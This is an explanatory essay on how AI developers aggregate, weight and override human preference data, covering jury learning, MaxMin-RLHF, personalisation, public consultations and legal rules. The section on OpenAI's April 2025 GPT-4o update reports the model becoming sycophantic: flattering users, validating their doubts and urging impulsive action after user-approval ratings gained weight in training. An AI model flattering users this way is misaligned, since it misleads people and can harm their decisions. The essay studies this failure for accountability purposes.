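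### Choosing a jury

A developer who knows which rater made each judgment can decide explicitly whose judgments count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for this and tested it on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, using the comment's text, the rater's other scores and the groups the rater belongs to.
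2. The developer describes a jury, for example 12 seats with half reserved for women.
3. The program fills the seats with randomly chosen raters who fit the description, predicts each one's score and takes the average.
4. It repeats this with 100 juries and uses the median result as the verdict.

The developer can also see how many of the juries would have decided the other way. The makeup of a jury can depend on the comment, so that a comment about a religion gets more jurors who practise that religion.

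Eighteen volunteer and community moderators designed juries, 16 of which could be analysed. On average, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found in the original data, and they changed about 14% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The changed decisions tended to involve comments that had divided the raters. Some changes may have come from the new prediction method instead of the juries' membership, because the ordinary classifier did not model individual raters. Running the same system with a jury in the dataset's original proportions would separate the two effects.

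Until recently, developers had little data for applying this method to chatbot responses. HH-RLHF has one rater per prompt and doesn't identify that person. Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues released, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. The typical rater took part in 26 conversations, and at least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts. A developer could use these records to predict individual raters' choices and check the predictions against real groups' choices. But even an accurate prediction would lack the authority of a representative panel, because the jurors never saw the response or discussed it.

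### Optimising for the worst-off group

Developers can also protect a minority without deciding in advance who belongs to it. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They retrain each reward model on its own raters, reassign the raters, and repeat until the groups stop changing. While training the language model, they repeatedly identify the group with the lowest reward and adjust the model to raise that reward.

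To show why this might be needed, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters and trained a single reward model on their combined choices. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, its accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained for the worst-off group beat the starting model 60% of the time by the minority's standard, compared with 45% for a model trained on the ten-to-one data. Results for the majority also improved slightly. But the test used only 50 prompts, and simulated raters who follow one of two written instructions are much easier to sort into groups than real people.

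The method's result also depends on where the developer sets zero on each group's scale. Suppose the model gives the grieving user response A, the secular answer, with probability q, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, as there usually would be. If the developer measures each rater's benefit from the response they like less, the 60 get q each on average and the 40 get 5(1 - q). The smaller benefit is largest at q = 5/6, where the two are equal, so the model gives the secular answer 83% of the time. If the developer instead measures each rater's loss from the response they like more, the 60 lose 1 - q each on average and the 40 lose 5q. The larger loss is smallest at q = 1/6, so the model gives the secular answer 17% of the time.

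Both calculations use the same gains of 1 and 5. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so preference data can't show which calculation is right. Someone has to decide what counts as being badly off.

*MPO* (2025) accepts the aim of worst-group optimisation but argues that MaxMin-RLHF has notable practical limitations. It proposes mixing preferences in a later processing step. It also shows that optimising for the worst-off group is equivalent to summing the groups' rewards with the least favourable weights. The method therefore still weights groups, even though the developer never specifies the weights.

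### Offering more than one answer

A chatbot doesn't always have to choose between conflicting preferences. It could offer the grieving user both kinds of comfort, or ask whether faith is important to them. There is some evidence that people like balanced answers on divisive subjects. In PRISM, where raters discussed topics such as abortion and religion, Movva and colleagues found that a neutral tone raised a response's win rate by 9 points, and answering a question about abortion with substantive information raised it by 11.

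To decide when to offer several answers, a developer needs to know where raters are divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something about the raters or their task affects how they judge the response. The range doesn't show whether the cause is values, haste or confusion, so the developer would still need to investigate.

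The model must also produce answers that differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among replies to everyday requests, written to express different values. They scored each participant's choices on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. Participants varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expression sides, a range that covered only 41% of participants. Participants could also choose an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3, but the analysis left out those choices, so it may understate how satisfied people are with typical answers.

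Asking a model for more replies doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers drew four replies from the same model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. When they instead told the model to write four replies that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

The variety of replies also affects training. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models each set of values using pairs of ordinary replies, but the trained models did little better than the originals. Models trained on pairs drawn from the more varied replies won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so these figures don't measure how satisfied people would be.

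Offering several answers won't work for every system. A moderation filter has to keep a post or remove it, and a chatbot shouldn't present a false claim about a medicine as one view among several.

### Giving different people different answers

If the chatbot knows which comfort each person wants, it can give A to the 60 and B to the 40. The total benefit is then 260, more than either answer alone could provide. Personalisation also removes the need to compare one person's gain with another's, since nobody has to give anything up.

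Movva and colleagues tested which preferences vary enough between raters to make this worthwhile. They used Community Alignment, where they could follow each rater across many conversations, and repeated their regression for each feature with a separate coefficient for every rater. They assumed that these coefficients follow a bell curve across raters, and estimated its average and standard deviation, τ. A large τ means raters differ a lot, even if most of them lean the same way.

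Raters' preferences varied most on the choice between lists and paragraphs, with a τ of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next highest. Raters on average strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A single model trained on everyone's votes would tend to give those people lists too.

The test could only measure features that the method had found in this dataset, so the result doesn't mean that people differ more about formatting than about religion or politics. Zhang and colleagues' survey, which used replies written to express opposing values, found wide differences in values.

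Movva and colleagues then modelled individual raters' preferences for lists or paragraphs. They learned an average coefficient from the less active raters and adjusted it for each more active rater using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the rater's other choices by up to 1.1%, which is small but came from a single feature. When they had only a few conversations to learn from, choosing ones where the two responses differed sharply in format worked better than choosing at random.

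They deliberately left political preferences alone. Wrongly giving a user paragraphs instead of lists does little harm, but a user who gets only political answers they agree with may stop encountering good objections. People's choices can also differ from what they say they want, as in the smart pantry example. Methods that personalise everything at once might predict choices better, but the developer couldn't easily tell whether a method was adjusting the layout or the politics.

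The argument is weaker when users openly ask for something, such as religious comfort, because the chatbot isn't then deciding for them, as it would be if it guessed their religion from their past choices. Zhang and colleagues trained models on particular values as an experiment, but say they don't advocate deploying models optimised for only one set of values.

### Differences within groups

Gordon and colleagues' results suggest that group labels, which developers often use to infer what people value, leave out a great deal. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a model that made one prediction for everybody predicted individual raters' scores with an average error of 0.90. Adding the raters' race, gender, politics and other group information cut the error to 0.81, while adding each rater's identity, which let the model learn from that person's other scores, cut it to 0.61.

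Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Some of the rest may reflect raters' habits, such as giving every comment a high score, rather than their values. Still, a developer who reserves one seat for "the conservative view" will often misrepresent individual conservatives. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid group labels by sorting raters according to their choices, but two or three reward models can't capture every difference either.

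### When the minority keeps losing

Counting everyone equally can still give a minority less than its share of the decisions. The Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, collected about 18 million choices from 1.3 million people. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed using these choices to decide new cases. The method represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the people at risk, then averages the lists.

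Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this averaging for two groups whose members agree among themselves. They treat each group's weights as an arrow and measure disagreement by the angle between the two arrows. If everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the angle widens. By their formula, a 40% minority wins 37% of disputed cases at 90 degrees and 26% at 150 degrees.

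Dishonesty makes this worse, because the majority can always exaggerate its weights to bring the average back to what it really wants. The two groups' reports don't always settle into a stable pattern, but when they do, the majority wins every dispute.

Other rules treat minorities differently. Taking the median of each weight lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone reports their preferences honestly. Choosing one person at random and following their preferences lets a 40% minority win 40% of disputes, and nobody gains by lying, but it leaves life-and-death decisions to chance. A chatbot that gave answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, regardless of who asked, would also be proportional, but a religious user would usually get the secular answer.

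*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested five rules that aim for proportionality over a series of decisions. On Moral Machine data, all five spread satisfaction more evenly than a single model trained on the combined preferences, and raised satisfaction among the less satisfied voters. Minorities tend to lose under simple rules, including the common practice of training one model on everybody's data, but these results show that they don't lose under every rule.

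### Prejudice presented as a value

Representing disagreement can preserve prejudice because it treats no judgment as mistaken. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists will produce a racist model. Worst-group optimisation could go further and prioritise prejudiced preferences. Raters who reject every reply in African American English (AAE) might form their own group, and if that group had the lowest reward, training would focus on raising it.

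A developer therefore needs to test for bias and contempt before deciding which preferences to represent. Suppose a rater says she marks down AAE because chatbots should sound formal. If she also marks down equally informal replies in other dialects, she is probably judging formality. If she objects only to AAE, her explanation doesn't fit her choices. Even a consistent preference for formality needn't determine how the chatbot writes to everyone else. A preference about the replies other people get is a nosy preference, and the chatbot can use formal English with her without using it with them.

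### Correcting a sample or granting standing

Giving a group more weight can mean two different things. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users belong to a religious minority, but only 5% of its raters do. 80% of the minority raters and 40% of the others say a joke mocking the religion is harmful.

| Minority's share of the vote | Basis for that share | Vote that the joke is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Raters as hired | 42% |
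| 20% | Share of users | 48% |
| 50% | Extra standing | 60% |

Raising the minority's share from 5% to 20% corrects the sample. To justify this change, the developer needs evidence about who uses the chatbot and reason to think the minority raters resemble the minority users. If there are only a few minority raters, the extra weight also magnifies their mistakes. The Stanford textbook recommends stratified sampling, in which the developer sets a minimum number of people from each group before collecting any judgments. This method usually takes more judgments to reach the same overall accuracy, but it relies less on a handful of people.

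Raising the share to 50% reverses the verdict, and no count of users can justify the increase. The developer needs a moral reason to give these people a larger say, for example that they will suffer most of the harm. It might also believe that they understand the joke better, in which case it should reduce their weight if their judgments turn out to be no more accurate than other people's. The moderators who designed juries for Gordon and colleagues gave both kinds of reason. Seven mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge, and six mentioned past harm or marginalisation.

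Even the 20% figure depends on whom the sample is meant to represent. The joke may hurt people who have never used the chatbot, and a sample of users leaves them out. A survey can show how many people are in each group, but not whether those who would be mocked should count for more than those who would laugh.

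## Who decides on an override, and how it is made public

In practice, the developer's employees choose how much weight each group's judgments get. They write the specification, which describes how the model should behave, set the weights of the reward signals, and decide whether to release the model. OpenAI has published accounts of several such decisions, including one it now calls wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

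In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

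An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 0.5 points below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 point above. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the weight, the flattering response scores 0.8 × 0.5 - 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.1 points higher. With a penalty β of 0.1 and a starting model that produces both responses equally often, this change in weight raises the trained model's rate of flattery from 12% to 73%. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

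Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts.

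The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who blamed unintended effects of the system message launched with the update. But in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

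OpenAI should have overridden the users' votes before the release. Its own specification already discouraged sycophancy, so it wouldn't have needed to invent a standard after seeing the votes. It also had reason to doubt that the votes measured the right thing. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at that moment. A person can enjoy hearing that a quarrel was entirely the other side's fault, then regret acting on it a week later.

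The decision was harder than it looks now, because the testers' complaint was vague, and a company that let a few employees' sense of tone outweigh every test would often override users' preferences on matters of taste. But OpenAI could have delayed the release and looked for the cause of the complaint before siding with either the testers or the users. For example, it could have shown the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and checked whether the praise changed. A large difference would have been much better grounds for an override than the testers' vague complaint.

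Since then, OpenAI has committed to treating behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these commitments.

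### What the developers' specifications say

The standard that OpenAI failed to apply comes from its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes, and that a broad group of staff from different functions approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Outsiders have no vote, but they can comment, and OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback.

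The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that it is built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports two points that bear directly on overrides. First, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules, reasoning that style should follow each user's preferences, as shown by their comments and context. Second, the model must still approach questions objectively. It may adopt a particular perspective if a user explicitly asks for it, but not merely because it expects the user to like it.

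OpenAI defers to users on style but not to their presumed wishes on contested questions. In March it explained that if someone wants a different stance on the facts, an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. It also ruled out white lies that amount to sycophancy. Under such a rule, a thumbs-up for a one-sided political answer is weak evidence that the answer was right, unless the user had asked for one side.

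Anthropic takes a similar position in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. It asks Claude to serve people across political and moral divides, much as a judge or civil servant does, and by default to give balanced information on contested questions without volunteering opinions on heated ones. It also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to make them rely on it more than they would want on reflection. What people would want on reflection resembles Harsanyi's true preferences, and using this standard gives Anthropic a reason to discount approval that users wouldn't endorse later.

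Neither document settles many hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Model Spec close to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model how to handle difficult cases. The sketch about a religion's food rules would be a difficult case.

A specification describes how a model should behave, which may differ from how it does behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the updated guidelines. Outsiders can check some of these differences. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their developers' published rules, using other models as judges, so its results depend partly on how those models interpret the rules.

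Outsiders can't check what happened to the preference data. OpenAI leaves its training methods out of the Spec because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. Readers can learn from the Spec that OpenAI wants objective answers, but not how many votes it reversed to get them.

### Asking the public about a specification

OpenAI has also asked people outside the company what its rules should be. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

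Participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four responses to each without reading the Model Spec. Three of the responses expressed different views of the ideal answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

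The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the Spec's text. OpenAI could estimate how much by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. In the other, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to participants'. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. Proposals from both methods then went through internal review, and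 OpenAI never asked participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI services company, lists what happened to three proposals:

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its subject, including a particular politician or party | Adopted | The earlier wording was less explicit |
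| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | In line with OpenAI's earlier intentions, but safeguards need more work |

OpenAI refused to allow tailored political content, overriding participants' preferences on grounds of harm rather than bias. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a single persuasive letter to a farmer looks harmless. OpenAI says its study couldn't reveal dangers that appear only at scale, such as a campaign sending a million letters, each adjusted to its reader's fears. It also forbids campaigns from using its products for individualised or segmented messages. The reasoning is sound up to a point, but OpenAI chose the prompts. A better survey would have described the danger and then asked participants whether they still favoured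 the change.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows how the method of summarising opinions can hide a disagreement. It released criteria that the same participants had written or rated for 986 prompts. Participants scored each criterion from -10 to 10, where a negative score meant the model should avoid the behaviour. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the response both to state a clear moral objection to discrimination and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone.

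A response can hardly make the moral objection and keep a neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset that keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. Under the criteria kept for this prompt, the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the advantages of women leaders, and not encourage men-only advertising. The moral objection and the neutral tone are both left out. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

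Even the scoring formula for the full version involves a choice about whose views count. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 8 contributes 8 points, while one that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If the formula used a square root, the second would contribute 20. In a separate study, the full and short versions both predicted individual participants' choices between two responses a little over 60% of the time, so the scores reflect opinion only roughly.

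### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants were chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. Most statements that people voted on had broad support, but two groups with different opinions emerged.

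The organisers chose principles that both groups supported. Polis measures this by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. If 60% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other support it, it scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, although overall support is still 60% when the groups are equal in size. This protects a minority group from principles it strongly rejects.

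About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution using Constitutional AI. The model trained on the public version showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, the multiple-choice test about social groups. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless.

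This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model more prejudiced or less capable. It doesn't show that public participation reduced the bias, because a similar emphasis on impartiality might have had the same effect if Anthropic's staff had written it. The test also provides little evidence about dialect or disputes over free speech.

The organisers kept important choices for themselves. They limited participation to Americans, screened for some familiarity with AI, supplied the first statements, and removed submissions that were hateful, off topic or duplicates. They also merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing responses. Anthropic was free to ignore the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

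OpenAI's survey and the Anthropic project both looked mainly for preferences that most participants shared, which limits how much they can guide overrides. The Anthropic project left out statements that put the common good above individual liberty, and statements that did the reverse, because the groups disagreed about them. This is a reasonable way to write rules that many people can accept, but it leaves the developer to decide the questions that divide the public.

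### What the law requires

Laws limit some of these decisions, though they mostly apply to particular uses of AI. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that learn from data to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article also covers how they label data and what they assume the data measures. It would apply to preference data used to train a system that ranks job applicants, but not to a general chatbot merely because people ask it for career advice. Providers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

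These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

In the United States, by contrast, federal orders have focused on ideological bias. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order that made it policy to develop AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A second order that July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Suppliers must aim for truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lists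 diversity, equity and inclusion among objectionable ideologies. It doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public, but a company that trains one model for all its customers might apply the same rules to everyone.

A third order, from December 2025, directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides them. The order criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it could force models to give false results. A president can direct federal agencies this way but can't repeal a state law by executive order alone.

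The European and American approaches could conflict over a hiring tool that scores applicants lower for writing in African American English (AAE). A European provider with a similar dialect problem may have to correct it, while an American critic might call the same correction an altered output. Whether the original score was truthful depends on whether it was meant to predict employers' reactions or measure ability. To defend the correction under either approach, a developer needs to say what the score is for and show that dialect distorts it.

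### Whether developers have the standing to decide

Critics of developer control can point out that a few hundred people at a handful of companies influence what hundreds of millions read, and no user can vote them out. The companies also have a commercial interest in pleasing users. OpenAI went ahead with the GPT-4o update because users liked it. OpenAI has committed not to optimise for revenue or for time users spend without benefit, but outsiders have little way to verify this.

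Employees may also mistake their own opinions for neutrality. The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* criticised OpenAI's research on political bias for never defining "bias". OpenAI instead measured, among other things, whether ChatGPT expressed personal political opinions, echoed users' heated language or covered only one side. These may be worth avoiding, but a model could avoid all three and still present facts selectively. Without a definition, readers can't tell whether a change corrected an error or reflected a preference for detached answers.

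Deferring to raters doesn't solve the problem of legitimacy, because nobody elected them either. A developer that presents raters' votes as the will of the public commits the misattribution that Coyne warns about. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly.

Competition provides some accountability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) expects businesses that put overly restrictive rules on their users to lose out in an open market. People can leave a chatbot that lectures them, but they are less likely to leave one that flatters them. A speaker of African American English whose posts are wrongly removed by a filter may never learn which company's model was responsible. People harmed by someone else's chatbot aren't its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

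Governments have a better claim to represent the public than companies do, and laws can protect people who never use a product. But governments are also slow and have their own political aims. A government that decides which answers are neutral could do more damage than a company, since people can't easily switch to another government.

The strength of a developer's claim to decide therefore depends on the question. It needs little standing to correct a misreading of dialect or to refuse to help a poisoner. Its claim is much weaker when it settles the argument about religious satire for every user in the world. In that case it could leave more of the choice to users, or to a representative panel with real authority. The two public exercises described above gave participants no such authority, so they were consultations. A consultation can still improve a decision, but the developer shouldn't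 describe it as the public's choice.

### What to record

Other people can challenge an override only if they know about it, whoever makes the decision. The specifications set the standard, and OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to its Spec, but neither the specifications nor the log covers changes to preference data. Developers could publish a short record of each significant override. The table shows what such a record might contain, using an invented case in which a developer corrects a dialect penalty.

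| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard and its date | "Dialect doesn't count when judging hostility", in the rules since March |
| Raters and their task | 400 contractors, 6% of whom speak AAE, who marked the more hostile of two replies |
| What the data would have taught | To mark AAE replies as more hostile |
| Evidence | Raters marked the AAE version as more hostile in 58% of 2,000 counterfactual pairs |
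| Grounds | Bias; most raters said dialect shouldn't count |
| Remedies tried first | A note explaining the grammar, which reduced the figure from 64% |
| Change made | Dialect effect subtracted from the reward; original labels kept |
| Who decided, and who disagreed | A named team; two reviewers wanted new raters instead |
| Effects | Gap on new counterfactual pairs now 51%; detection of real abuse in AAE down by 1 point |
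| What nobody tested | Other dialects; replies longer than a page |
| Review | In six months, with an address for complaints |

Several of these entries are meant to prevent mistakes described earlier. The date of the standard shows whether the developer adopted it before or after seeing the votes. Describing the raters and their task makes it harder to present the raters as the public. Reporting what a model would have learned from the data lets readers judge how far the developer departed from it. The developer should name harm as the grounds when harm is the reason, as it was when OpenAI refused to allow tailored political content.

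The record should include dissent because a developer can easily dismiss it at the time. In the GPT-4o case, the testers' unease turned out to be OpenAI's most useful warning. A written entry would have required someone to explain before the release why users' approval outweighed that unease. The record should also include decisions not to override, at least when testers or outside critics have asked for an override. Otherwise it would have left out the decision to release the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI followed the users' votes.

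The entry on effects has to report losses as well as gains. In the invented case, the 1-point drop in detecting abuse matters because the people most exposed to that abuse are often AAE speakers too. They might think the gains justify this loss, but they can't say so unless they know about it.

Developers will have reasons to keep some details private. Publishing every overridden label on requests about poisons could show people which requests come closest to getting a harmful answer, and raters' identities and individual answers are personal data. Companies also regard their preference data as a competitive advantage. These concerns justify withholding particular examples, but rarely the standard for overriding labels, the number overridden or the grounds for doing so. An outside auditor could inspect the withheld material and report whether the public summary is accurate. The American order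 on federal purchases similarly lets suppliers disclose ideological judgments through specifications, system prompts and evaluations without disclosing the model's weights.

A developer makes thousands of small choices about data, and publishing a record of each would bury the important ones. It could report an override individually only if it passes a threshold, such as changing the model's usual answer on a contested subject or noticeably changing how the model treats a group of people. It could report routine removals of careless batches as a total, broken down by the raters' backgrounds where it knows them. If a filter for careless work removed 4% of most groups' ratings and 15% of one group's, readers would have reason to ask whether it was removing careless ratings or sincere disagreement.
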